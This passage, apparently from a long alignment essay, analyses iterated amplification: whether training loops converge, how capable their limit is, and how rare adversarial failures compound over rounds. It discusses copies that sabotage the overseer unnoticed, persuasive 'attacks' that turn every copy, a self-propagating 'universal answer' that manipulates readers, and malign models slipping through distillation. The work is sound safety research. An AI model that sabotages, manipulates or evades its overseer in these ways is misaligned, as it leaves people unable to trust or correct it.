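so the process settles within ε / (1 − (1 − α)M) of X*ₐ. With M = 1, this is the ε/α that Flouro and Chadwick were looking for, or 0.1 if ε is 0.01 and α is 0.1. But ε is now a total variation distance. By the inequality from the section on benchmarks, keeping it below 0.01 takes an excess training loss of no more than about 0.0003 bits.

With amplification, M can be as large as the number of queries N, so the coupling argument guarantees a contraction only if α is above (N − 1)/N. In the permutation example, more than half the training answers must come from the reference. With α = 0.6, the contraction factor is 0.8, and an ε of 0.01 leads to a distance of at most 0.05 from the anchored fixed point. With ten queries per question, the reference must supply more than 90% of the answers.

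The same threshold appears in research on models that learn from their own selected outputs. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025), a model produces K candidate answers and a person picks one, and is more likely to pick a better one. People differ in their tastes and are not fully consistent. The next model learns from a mixture of the chosen answers and a fixed reference, which has weight α. Zhao and colleagues prove that selection increases total variation distance by at most a factor of K, since it depends on K samples from the model. The loop is therefore a contraction when α is above (K − 1)/K, or 3/4 for four candidates. It is not known whether the loop always converges for smaller α.

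Without any reference, the loop converges, under some conditions, to a model that gives only the highest-rated answers. But a small change in the ratings can have a large effect on this limit. If two answers are tied for the highest rating, the model keeps both in their original proportions. If one rating then rises even slightly, that answer eventually replaces the other completely. With α above the threshold, a small change in the ratings has only a small effect on the limit.

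Zhao and colleagues also consider an idealised version with infinitely many candidates, for which the threshold (K − 1)/K would rise to 1 and allow only the reference. Selection then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that reflects its rating and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This can greatly increase the total variation distance between two distributions. If the better of two answers has a factor of 10 and the worse has a factor of 1, distributions that give the better answer probabilities of 1% and 2% end up giving it about 9% and 17%, so the distance between them grows from 0.01 to nearly 0.08.

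The Hilbert projective metric avoids this problem by comparing ratios of probabilities instead of differences. Selection multiplies the odds of the better answer by 10 in both models, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. Mixing in the reference then brings the two models closer together. Zhao and colleagues use this metric to prove convergence for much smaller values of α. Any α above zero is enough if the reference is the initial model, that model gives the highest-rated answers some probability, and no rating is arbitrarily close to zero.

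## How capable the limit can be

A training loop that settles down is of little use if it settles on a weak model. In 2017 Christiano argued that iterated amplification need not have this problem, and that it could produce a model as capable as the learning algorithm allows. If it falls short of that, developers who train less carefully will have better models. Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy can eventually train benign models with state-of-the-art performance at "perhaps as high as 50%". The half of this claim about staying benign needs its own argument. The half about performance rests on three premises:

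- Crossing: for every level of capability short of the maximum, there is some model below that level whose amplified version is above it.
- Monotonicity: if one model is at least as capable as another, then H with copies of the first is at least as capable as H with copies of the second.
- Lossless distillation: the trained model is at least as capable as the amplified system, up to the learner's ceiling, which is the highest capability the learning algorithm can reach however good its training signal.

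### The argument on a single scale

Suppose capability is a single number, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. Let T(c) be the level that amplification reaches from level c, and let C be the learner's ceiling. Let s be the lowest level that no model in the sequence exceeds, and suppose s is below C.

If s were below C, the crossing premise would give a level a below s for which T(a) is above s. Some model in the sequence is better than a, since otherwise the limit would be at most a. By monotonicity, amplifying that model gives at least T(a), which is above s. Distillation keeps this gain up to C, so the next model exceeds s. This contradicts the definition of s, so s equals C. Applying the crossing premise to C shows that the models reach C after finitely many rounds, unless C is the top of the scale.

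For example, if H solves 10% of the questions and forwards the rest, then T(c) = 0.1 + 0.9c. One round of amplification lifts a model past 50% if it starts between about 44.4% and 50%, and a round can cross every other level below 100% in the same way. With a ceiling of 90%, a model that starts at zero rises to 10%, 19% and 27% in the first three rounds and reaches the ceiling in round 22. With a ceiling of 100%, it keeps getting closer to the ceiling but never reaches it.

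Monotonicity can fail if H checks a better model less carefully. H might check every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time and catch nine errors in ten, so that 99% of the final answers are correct. If H then trusts a model that is right 98% of the time and stops checking, only 98% are correct.

### When capabilities cannot be ranked

Christiano thought of capabilities as a lattice rather than a single scale, with two models usually incomparable because each is better at something. Amplification can be similarly uneven across tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations. The teams' performance relative to a single agent ranged from 80.8% better on financial reasoning that splits into parts to 70.0% worse on sequential planning.

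In a lattice, the proof fails at the step where some model in the sequence is inferred to be better than a. Suppose that the models' scores for arithmetic and bridge design both rise towards 0.5 without reaching it, so that s is 0.5 for both. If a scores 0.5 for arithmetic and 0.2 for design, it is below s, and amplifying it might lead well past s. But no model in the sequence is as good as a at arithmetic, so monotonicity does not apply. The proof needs the further premise that some model in the sequence is at least as good as a in every respect.

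Distillation can also undo the gain. Suppose amplification always improves arithmetic, but improves design only when the model's arithmetic is better than the learner can master. Once the model reaches its ceiling in arithmetic, H can only teach it more arithmetic, which it can't learn. Its design skills stay poor, although it could have learned good design from better examples. This can't happen when capability is a single scale, because the learner can learn any improvement up to its ceiling.

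### A fixed point below the ceiling

Now suppose that H solves 25% of the questions, gets another 25% wrong and forwards the remaining half. Then

T(c) = 0.25 + 0.5c.

This map is a contraction with a factor of 0.5, so it has a unique fixed point at 50%. Starting from zero, the model reaches 25%, 37.5% and 43.75% in the first three rounds, and it never passes 50%, even if the learner's ceiling is 90%. Every round improves the model, T is monotonic and distillation loses nothing. Only the crossing premise fails, because amplification never takes a model from below 50% to above it.

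The same thing happens at any fixed point c of a monotonic T, because if a is at or below c, then T(a) is at most T(c) = c. The crossing premise therefore implies that amplification has no fixed point below the maximum. The converse also holds if T is continuous and there is a single scale.

To reach the learner's ceiling, amplification only has to improve the model at each level between its starting point and that ceiling. In the majority-vote example where H solves 5% of the questions independently, a model that starts at 0% gets stuck at about 6%, but one that starts at 50% goes all the way up. A pretrained model may therefore start above a fixed point that would have stopped an untrained one.

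A contraction has a single limit, but that limit need not be high. T(c) = 0.1 + 0.9c and T(c) = 0.25 + 0.5c are both contractions, but the first converges to 1 and the second to 0.5. A guarantee that the model is close to the limit X* also means that it can't score much better than X*.

Steady improvement does not guarantee a highly capable limit either. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a theoretical paper on self-improving coding agents, points out that if quality has a fixed maximum, total future gains cannot exceed the remaining distance to it. The gains must eventually shrink, possibly long before the model gets near the maximum.

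### What sets the level of the fixed point

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, measured something close to such a map in a language model. Their amplification step involves no human. The model solves a problem, then solves it again with its previous solution in view, and repeats this. If each step corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b, then an accuracy of c becomes

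f + (1 − f − b)c,

which has its fixed point at f/(f + b). With f and b both equal to 0.25, this is the map 0.25 + 0.5c again.

On two sets of competition mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters corrected 3.84% of its wrong answers per step and changed 1.96% of its right answers to wrong ones. Wu and colleagues used these rates to calculate an average accuracy limit of 65.4%. Actual accuracy rose from 53.8% to 63.6% in ten steps. When they instead showed the model a solution to an unrelated problem, it corrected far more wrong answers per step (14.4%) but also changed 13.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. The calculated limit was 49.6%, and accuracy fell to 50.6%.

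*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives the same threshold for groups of models that read one another's answers. If their average accuracy is above f/(f + b), a round of discussion lowers it.

The limit therefore depends on the ratio of corrections to new mistakes, not on how much a single round helps. A step that corrects 2% of wrong answers and never spoils a right one slowly brings accuracy to 100%. A step that corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones makes fast progress at first, but accuracy stops at 67%. Christiano remarks that amplification is useful even if ten copies are only slightly better than one. However, a slight improvement is enough only if H can still achieve one when the model is much better.

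Wu and colleagues also train the model on its refined solutions. They prove that with exact training, the trained model's first attempt after n rounds matches the initial model's attempt number n + 1. Exact training therefore saves refinement steps but leads to the same limit. In their experiment, the trained model averaged 67.4% after ten further refinements, slightly above the limit calculated for the initial model. The difference could be chance, since the test sets were small, but real training may also have changed the rates f and b, which the calculation treats as constant.

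### What a fixed teacher costs

Anchoring the training data to a fixed reference can guarantee convergence, but it also affects how capable the limit is. Without amplification, the limit is the reference itself. Flouro and Chadwick call this "desirable, not a limitation", because they aim to reproduce the original teacher faithfully. For iterated amplification it would defeat the purpose, since the model would end up no better than the reference.

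When amplified answers make up the rest of the training data, the limit can exceed the reference but still suffers. Take the human who solves 10% of questions and forwards the rest, for whom the limit would normally be 100%. If a tenth of the training answers come from a reference that is right 30% of the time, each round turns an accuracy of c into

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9c) = 0.12 + 0.81c,

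which settles at 63%. Reducing the reference's share to 1% raises the limit to 94%. Developers could also let training settle and then make the resulting model the new reference. Repeating this would give limits of 81%, 90% and so on towards 100%. But each replacement loosens the tie to the original reference, and any errors the settled model has picked up become part of the new one.

Having no fixed component at all can be worse. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, trained a model to match the predictions of a teacher that had seen a solution most of the model's samples agreed on. Training was stable when the teacher was a frozen copy of the model. It collapsed within five steps when the teacher shared the student's parameters, and every sampled response ran to the maximum length without giving an answer. *The Teacher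 Is Already Inside* (2026) reports a related problem with a teacher made by exaggerating the difference between earlier and later stages of a model's computation. If developers keep recomputing this teacher from the current model, the exaggeration compounds and there is no stable fixed point, but if they compute it from the frozen initial model, the fixed point is the teacher itself.

As a compromise, Wu and colleagues had a frozen teacher look at solutions written by the current model. After training and ten refinements, this gave an average accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 61.1% when the initial model wrote the solutions. The frozen teacher did not prevent progress as long as the solutions it looked at kept improving.

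### Tasks that no amount of amplification reaches

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) calls this kind of barrier an obstruction. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper group, such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never gives one at least as good as any policy in the upper group. If T is monotonic, a fixed point below the maximum always creates an obstruction, with the policies no better than the fixed point in the lower group and all others in the upper group. Christiano also observed that if repeated amplification from scratch converges to a policy Ω, which is much like HCH, then anything Ω can't do is out of reach.

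Christiano's test case was a good textbook on general relativity, written by copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, with each copy working for a single day. Perhaps no such person could come to understand general relativity in a day. The copies would then have to explain the theory correctly together, with the understanding spread across many of them and no single copy having all of it. He thought this sounded like a hard problem.

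In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano guessed that ten levels of people, each with a day and ten queries, would be roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could pass one another references to other copies. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who would do three million years of work in total. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter he was answering replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

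### The Go-playing network

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more general objection by asking what would happen without an outside score like the one AlphaGo Zero gets from the rules of Go. In his example, a neural network plays Go and chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for more steps. Someone trains a second network to predict the first one's internal state after 100 steps, starts the first network from that state, trains on the result of another 200 steps, and so on. One might expect the play to keep improving, because the original network's moves were aimed at winning.

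Running the network for longer won't necessarily make it arbitrarily good. No outside signal shows whether its moves are getting better or worse, so they can be judged only by the evaluation the network converges to, or by the evaluations it shifts between if it doesn't converge. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only to the extent that whatever it amplifies would already become very smart in the limit.

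Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He did not consider this a strong objection because he expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, but he doubted that people who each last a day could, especially if the early models imitate someone less able than an average person.

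Both sides thus accept that the human determines the height of the fixed point, but disagree about how high it is. Experiments with models that improve without human help give Yudkowsky's worry some support. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe that demonstrated self-improvement tends to be stronger where the outside check is more reliable, with proof checkers at the top. They describe a study in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, but a single verification step in round three restarted progress. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small model taught itself to do better on logic puzzles about two or three people, but without the correct answers it struggled to produce the training signal it needed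 for puzzles about six to eight people.

However, the model of Wu and colleagues gained almost ten percentage points with no outside check, so progress is possible without feedback. Iterated amplification also has a check that these loops lack, because H works on the questions in every round. How capable the limit can be depends on whether H can still tell a better answer from a worse one when both are well beyond what H could produce alone.

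### Predicting a human and satisfying one

Even if HCH is very capable, a trained version of it may not be. One such version, HCHᴾ, is built on a prediction algorithm P. Christiano also defined max-HCHᴬ, in which a reinforcement learner A looks for the answer that a human who consults max-HCHᴬ would rate most highly. By definition, neither system can be more capable than the algorithm it uses. Christiano did not know whether either could be as capable as its algorithm, but his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably could and HCHᴾ probably couldn't.

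Imitation and reinforcement learning might reach different fixed points. Suppose the learning algorithm could find the prime factors of a number too large for people to factor, even with many assistants. A human who consults a model that replies "I don't know" will also say "I don't know", so a perfect predictor keeps giving that reply. A model that gives the correct factors would also be a fixed point, because the human can multiply them to check and then repeat them. Imitation doesn't push the model from the first fixed point to the second, but reinforcement learning does, because the correct factors get a higher rating.

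Imitation can also be harder than the task itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that building a program to beat a great Go player is easier than building one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. A model trained by imitation may therefore be unable to become as capable as the same model trained directly on results. Christiano's 2017 argument used reinforcement learning, with the amplified overseer providing the reward. The premise of lossless distillation is harder to satisfy when the argument is applied to imitation.

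Christiano later identified a problem that affects reinforcement learning as well as amplification. To predict what a person will say, a model may need a detailed picture of what that person is thinking. Nobody can check its answers about those thoughts, so training can't directly reward true ones. Christiano expected that H's questions would eventually fail to bring out knowledge of this kind, so the distilled model would never use it. A competing system trained only for measurable results might use it freely. He knew of no approach that solved this problem.

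He also thought that the more guarded the human is about accepting advice, the less capable the resulting system will be, but the more likely it is to reflect the human's interests. For example, if the human refuses to rely on arguments they can't follow, the model can't mislead them with such arguments, but they can't learn from the sound ones either.

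## Rare harmful failures that multiply from round to round

So far, an error has meant that a copy of the model gave a wrong answer or no answer. Christiano also worried about a rarer and worse failure, in which a copy works against H. A wrong cost estimate makes a transit plan somewhat worse, but an adversarial copy could choose the subanswer that would do the most damage without H noticing.

Christiano's rough definition treats a model as a mixture that follows a policy benign on every input with probability 1 − ε and is an adversary with probability ε. The error bounds for contractions cover this case because every changed answer counts as an error, but they are the same for a 1% chance of a slip and a 1% chance of sabotage. Low average regret doesn't protect against sabotage either, and a test with 100,000 questions has about a 90% chance of missing an adversary that appears once in a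 million answers.

Suppose one bad copy is enough to spoil H's final answer. If H consults ten copies and each is bad 1% of the time, H's answer is bad 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the next model fails at that same rate, ten copies of it spoil 63% of H's answers, and after one more round the rate is above 99.9%. If a model starts with a failure rate of one in a million, the rate exceeds 60% after six rounds.

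The assumption is pessimistic, since H may recognise and discard some harmful subanswers. But with ten calls per question, H would have to catch more than 90% of them to stop the rate from growing.

### Three copies and a vote

Christiano called his proposed remedy reliability amplification. To make a decision, three copies of the model discuss the question and each proposes an action. Each copy then marks the proposals it approves of, and the group adopts the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

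At least two of the three copies are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, and the vote can't help in that case. Exactly one is bad with probability about 3ε. If the group then chose at random, it would adopt the bad proposal a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be about ε. The vote therefore helps only if the two good copies can recognise each other, or a good proposal, more often than chance. If they let the bad proposal through with probability q, the failure rate is roughly 3qε + 3ε². With ε at 1%, this is about 0.33% if q is 10%, and 0.03% if q is zero. Christiano expected q to be above zero in general, so that voting would divide a small failure rate by a constant instead of squaring it.

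Voting also has a cost, because copies that spend time criticising one another's proposals have less time to think about the question. Say that one vote divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while one step of ordinary amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. Together, a steps of amplification and b votes lower the failure rate if b log R is greater than a log R′, and they raise capability if aΔ′ is greater than bΔ. Some combination does both exactly when

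Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, suppose amplification multiplies the failure rate by 10 and adds three units of capability, while a vote divides the rate by 4 and removes one unit. Keeping the rate steady takes about 1.7 votes per step of amplification, which leaves a net gain of 1.3 units. If each vote removed two units, the votes would remove 3.3 units per step, more than amplification adds, and the model would get weaker. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain, and the whole procedure would also have to be efficient enough to use in training.

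### A threshold at one in 300

In the best case, where q is zero, whether voting keeps up depends on the starting rate. Let e be the failure rate of the current model. A group consisting of H and ten copies fails with probability of about 10e. If three such groups vote, the result fails with probability of about 3 × (10e)², so each round turns e into

300e².

This is smaller than e only if e is below 1/300. A rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% and then 0.0027%, while a rate of 1% rises to 3% and then 27%. The formula overstates large rates, but the exact calculation also shows the 1% rate rising, to 2.6%, 13% and then 86%.

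The vote can also come before H combines the answers, as it did in Christiano's early code. If three copies vote on each of the ten subquestions and H combines the winning answers, the failure rate becomes 10 × 3e² = 30e², with the same thirty calls to the model. A starting rate of 1% then falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.027% after two, but no vote checks how H combines the answers.

Distillation may introduce new failures too. If it adds a failure rate of δ each round, a stable rate has to satisfy

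e = 300e² + δ,

which has a solution only if δ is at most 1/1200, or about 0.083%. With δ at 0.05%, the rate settles at about 0.06%, provided that it starts below 0.27%. With δ at 0.1% there is no stable low rate, although this would be hard to see at first. Starting from zero, the formula gives a rate of only 0.35% after ten rounds, but 8.8% after fourteen.

### Whether training removes failures

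Training could also lower the failure rate. Christiano argued that reinforcement learning has some protection built in. If H's ratings run from 0 to 1 and go wrong 1% of the time, the expected rating of any action changes by at most 0.01. An action that H would normally rate 0 therefore still has a much lower expected rating than one that H would normally rate 1. The protection is incomplete if the learner doesn't reliably find the best-rated action.

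Richard Möhn set out to test this with funding from Christiano. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to convert the code of the 2018 experiments from supervised to reinforcement learning, deliberately make the overseer fail, and measure how this affected the overall failure rate. He wanted to find out whether iterated amplification needs a separate voting step.

Möhn's first experiments still used supervised learning, with a tiny model, easy tasks and short training runs. In one encouraging result, the model learned to be more reliable than its overseer, the deliberately faulty H with copies of the model. By Möhn's account, the other results either confirmed what Möhn already understood about the code or were useless because of mistakes. Möhn left alignment research in 2020 with the project unfinished.

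The encouraging result is plausible for random failures, since they give a network no pattern to learn and a model that gives its most likely answer will tend to leave them out. But training would probably reproduce a failure that always occurs on the same kind of question, because the network can learn when it occurs.

### What the good copies need to be able to do

Ordinary fault-tolerant computing can repeat a calculation three times and take the majority result because only one result is correct. But many of H's questions have several good answers. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree, there may be no way to identify the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

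A series of decisions is harder still. Three good copies may each propose a sensible first step from a different long plan. Choosing one commits the group to a plan that only one copy understands, and if that copy later fails, the others can't take over. Christiano's solution requires the copies to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

The copies also need roughly equal abilities. In an extreme case, the model is usually a friendly human but occasionally a malicious superintelligence. The superintelligence would probably win any debate with two humans. Even if the humans always rejected its proposal, it could steer them towards whichever of their own two proposals had a flaw too subtle for them to see. The probability that at least one of three copies is malicious is about 3ε, so voting could make failures more common.

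### Copies that fail together

The 300e² formula also assumes that copies fail independently. If every question has a 1% chance of producing a bad answer, a perfect vote of three reduces the failure rate to 0.03%. Voting doesn't reduce the rate at all if the 1% comes from one question in a hundred that always produces a bad answer.

Most models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a share c of a group's failures affects all three groups at once, and the rest are independent. For small e, each round turns e into roughly

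10ce + 300(1 − c)²e².

With c at 5%, the first term is half of e, so a rate that starts below about 0.18% still falls. With c at 20%, the first term is twice e, so the rate at least doubles each round, however small it starts. With ten calls per question, this form of voting cannot stop the rate from growing once more than a tenth of failures are shared.

Recent measurements of ordinary mistakes suggest that copies of one model share far more than that. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, with each model judging each answer ten times. On a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgements therefore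 carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found the same with 28 models on four tasks, including fact checking and code review. They estimated that the correlation between underlying tendencies to err averaged 0.84 for repeated samples from one model, with a median of 1.00. Taking the majority vote of three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. For open models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6.

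Li and Hai also derive the error rate that would remain with an infinitely large committee. By their formula, if each voter were wrong 1% of the time, the majority would be wrong 0.56% of the time at a correlation of 0.84, and 0.13% of the time at a correlation of 0.6. If H then made ten calls, even the lower rate would rise to 1.3%, more than the original 1%. At a correlation of 0.6, voting would reduce errors by more than the ten calls multiply them if the starting rate were below about 0.6%, but that calculation assumes that failures coincide less and less as they become rarer. Data on common mistakes can't establish this for rare sabotage, which might be more or less correlated.

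Some errors are so consistent that resampling rarely exposes them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports similar consistency in planning tasks. When a wrong plan beat a correct one in a vote among samples from one model, the same wrong plan won again in a second run in 24 of 25 cases.

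It matters for amplification which questions have consistent errors. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divided models' errors into a consistent part and a random part. The random share grew as models reasoned for longer. In larger models, errors on easy questions were more consistent. Errors on the hardest questions tended to be more random, but this trend was noisy. Amplification breaks hard questions into easy ones, so it may remove many of the random errors that voting could have corrected and leave more of the consistent ones.

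Using several different models could help, but the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that when one model was consistently wrong on a question, a second, larger model from another developer made the same consistent error only 9.6% of the time. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. The figures are compatible because the first includes cases where the second model was right. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so different models' errors may become less independent as models improve.

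Voting can still work well when errors are mostly random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small commercial model to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each sample has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and only one wrong answer is possible, this procedure picks the wrong move about once in a billion times.

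In an earlier test of 10,000 moves, each run twice, no move was wrong both times. But in the full solution, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since such answers often came from confused reasoning. The task also suited voting unusually well because the prompt gave the full strategy and each move had one correct answer that a program could compare exactly.

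### Inputs that turn every copy

With enough voters, a majority vote cancels out random failures but not shared ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared factors make each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

Christiano used the word "attack" for an input that makes a copy stop cooperating. He contrasted a person who has a destructive urge on one random day in a million with a person who hears a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Colleagues can outvote the first person, but if ten copies of the second hear the same argument, all ten may act on it.

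Security amplification is the problem of making a group harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano's approach breaks each question into simpler ones, so that no copy sees the whole of a complicated attack. Suppose the simplest attack on one copy has complexity k_A, and H can break any question into pieces of complexity at most k₀. If k₀ is below k_A, every piece is safe. A successful attack on the group would then have to survive being broken up, and Christiano hoped that repeating the process would make such attacks too complex to be practical.

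Christiano measured a question's complexity by how unlikely a random process is to produce it. Half the time, this process generates another question and picks one of its subquestions. A subquestion such as "when did this event happen?" can come from many larger questions, so it tends to be more probable, and hence simpler, than any one of them. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is at least as probable as the original question when the original accounts for no more than 1/32 of the total probability of all the questions that could lead to that subquestion. This means the subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about which question it came from. Christiano did not expect this to turn out to be the right definition.

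Developers could test part of the argument by checking questions for attacks on the overseer. Christiano estimated that ten people could check about two million random questions a year, and that a targeted search would find attacks at least ten times as often as random checking. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

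This protection makes the group somewhat less capable. A person may translate a sentence well without being able to explain how, so the translation gets worse if no copy is allowed to read the whole sentence. After enough rounds, the group might not know French at all and have to use a dictionary. Christiano accepted such losses as long as the group could recover the knowledge from outside sources. He left open whether enough copies of an overseer who answers only simple questions could still become arbitrarily capable, or would get stuck.

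## Whether the limit keeps the overseer's intentions

Even if no copy turns against H, the process could converge to answers that H never wanted. To tell whether it does, we need to define what H wants from a system whose answers H can't fully judge.

### What counts as keeping the intentions

One test is whether H, working without help, would approve of an answer. This works for small questions, but for a large one, such as a transit plan, H alone can't tell a sound answer from one that is only plausible, so H's approval mostly shows how convincing the answer is.

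H could instead consult copies of the model before judging. Christiano suggests something like this in *Humans Consulting HCH*, where he hopes that trained versions of HCH will match the human's enlightened judgement "as evaluated by HCH". A trained model that is still far from HCH can fail this test, because HCH is an outside standard. At the fixed point, the model always passes, because X* is by definition what H says after consulting X*. If X* recommends the first of two transit designs, H will recommend it too after consulting X*. Any other fixed point would also pass, however bad its advice.

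H could also ask the copies whether the answer X* gave is good. The reply could be no, for example because the answer looks rushed. But this reply also comes from X*, so a yes adds no independent evidence.

Christiano's own criterion concerns how a model produces its answers. He informally calls an agent benign if it isn't optimising for anything its overseer would not want. A benign model may recommend the worse design because it has misjudged the costs, but it won't look for the design that makes H most dependent on the model. Whether a model is benign is harder to verify than whether it performs well. In Yudkowsky's example, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it isn't also doing something else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

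### An answer that makes its readers repeat it

These criteria differ on cousin_it's "universal answer", a text that persuades anyone who reads it to give the same text as their own answer. If every copy gives this answer, H reads it and repeats it, so it is a fixed point and H with the copies' help fully approves of it. H would presumably reject it if given only a description. But H is no longer unaided after reading the text, so the first test works only if H can judge the answer without reading it. A model that had searched for such a text would not be benign, but T(X*) = X* holds however the text arose.

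Training by imitation is very unlikely to produce such a text by chance. But if a single exposure can persuade H, the text would spread from round to round like any other rare failure that one bad copy can cause. Reinforcement learning is more likely to find it, because a text that persuades H can also persuade H to rate it highly. Giving each question a budget, so that H answers without help at the lowest level, stops the text from sustaining itself. It can then enter only if a person writes it or someone puts it in a question.

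### Christiano's induction

Christiano argued in 2017, by induction, that every model in the process is benign. He assumed that H is benign. A benign overseer then trains a benign model, provided that the reward reflects the overseer's judgement and the training is robust. By robust he meant that the model stays benign on inputs unlike its training data, even if it is incompetent there. H with copies of that model is then a benign overseer for the next round. Christiano said that he had not formalised this argument and was not sure that anyone could do so completely.

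Wei Dai pointed out that the training step, distillation, might introduce harmful optimisation that wasn't in the amplified system. The amplified system would have to notice this and disapprove of it, but a system that does no harm itself can't necessarily detect harm in another model. A guarantee of good average performance doesn't help much, since the system could find the faults in every model except the one it is training.

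Christiano replied that about half of the system's top-level tasks would involve checking the current model, so a system that missed the model's faults would perform badly on average. This implies that the model is benign at most steps of training. Dai objected that if "most" means 99%, a run with more than 100 steps could still include malign models. Christiano proposed freezing a model that seems fine and continuing to test it for much longer. This protects the people who use the final model, but a malign helper from an earlier round may already have influenced the data that trained it.

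### From every round to the limit

Even a flawless induction covers only models reached after a finite number of rounds. Suppose a benign model has a 10% chance of producing a successor that isn't benign, and no later round repairs the damage. The chance that the model is still benign is 35% after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. Induction can therefore show that the model has some chance of being benign after every round, but in the limit that chance is zero.

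A property carries over to the limit if the policies that have it form a closed set, meaning that the limit of any convergent sequence of such policies also has the property. Policies whose chance of a harmful answer is at most 1% on every question form a closed set, but policies whose chance of a harmless answer is above zero do not. The induction must therefore preserve a fixed bound from round to round, which it can't do if each round makes the bound slightly worse. Christiano recognised that the probability of failure might grow exponentially during the induction, and said that the amplification step would then have to do more than preserve the property.

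Being benign may also not be a property of policies. Christiano defines it by what the model is optimising for, while the distance between policies compares only their answers. The answers could converge while the computation behind them keeps changing.

The model is more likely to end up benign if later rounds can repair damage. If each round also turns 40% of non-benign models back into benign ones, the chance that the model is benign settles at 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4), or 80%, whether or not the first model was benign.

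### What contraction changes

If amplification is a contraction, exact training reaches the same X* from every starting point. X* is benign if there is a closed, non-empty set of benign policies that amplification never leaves. A sequence that starts in this set stays in it and converges to X*, so X* is also in the set because the set is closed. X* is therefore benign even if the developers start from a malign model, although that model could still do harm during the early rounds.

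The outcome then depends on how H uses the help. Suppose H answers 10% of questions harmlessly without help, writes a harmful answer to another 1%, and forwards the rest to the model. The share of harmful answers settles at about 9%, whether the first model was harmless or always harmful.

The contraction factor also limits how far X* can lead H astray. For any helper Y,

d(T(Y), X*) = d(T(Y), T(X*)) ≤ L × d(Y, X*) ≤ L.

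Let Y be a model that leaves every answer blank, so H is effectively working alone. If L is 0.3, the probability that H alone gives any particular answer differs by at most 0.3 from its probability under X*. X* therefore can't mislead H very often, but it also can't raise H's chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. A small L protects H by ruling out most of the benefit of amplification. In the permutation example, amplification is a contraction only in the weighted distance, which allows large gains on the hardest questions but doesn't protect H comparably on them.

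All this assumes that H stays the same throughout. If an early model changes H's lasting habits, it changes T and therefore the limit. H might also stop contributing, a concern one reader raised about a version of HCH in which people can return to the same copy and continue the conversation. If the copy is more capable than H, H may do best by telling it to keep thinking. H then has little influence on the result, and amplification may no longer be a contraction.

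### A unique limit that is the worst possible

The single limit of a contraction need not be a good one, and it can even be the worst available.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example from performative prediction in which this happens even though every round of training reduces the loss. The model is a number θ, and using it produces the outcome y = sθ, where s is the sensitivity of the data to the model. The loss is

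−βyθ + (γ/2)θ².

Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, β and γ are both 1, and s is 0.75. The model θ = 1 produces an outcome of 0.75 and has a loss of −0.25. Retraining on that outcome gives θ = 0.75, which lowers the loss to about −0.28. But when the developers use the new model, the outcome falls to about 0.56 and the loss rises to about −0.14, which is worse than before retraining. Repeating this leads to θ = 0, where the loss is zero, even though every other model in the range has a lower loss on the data it produces.

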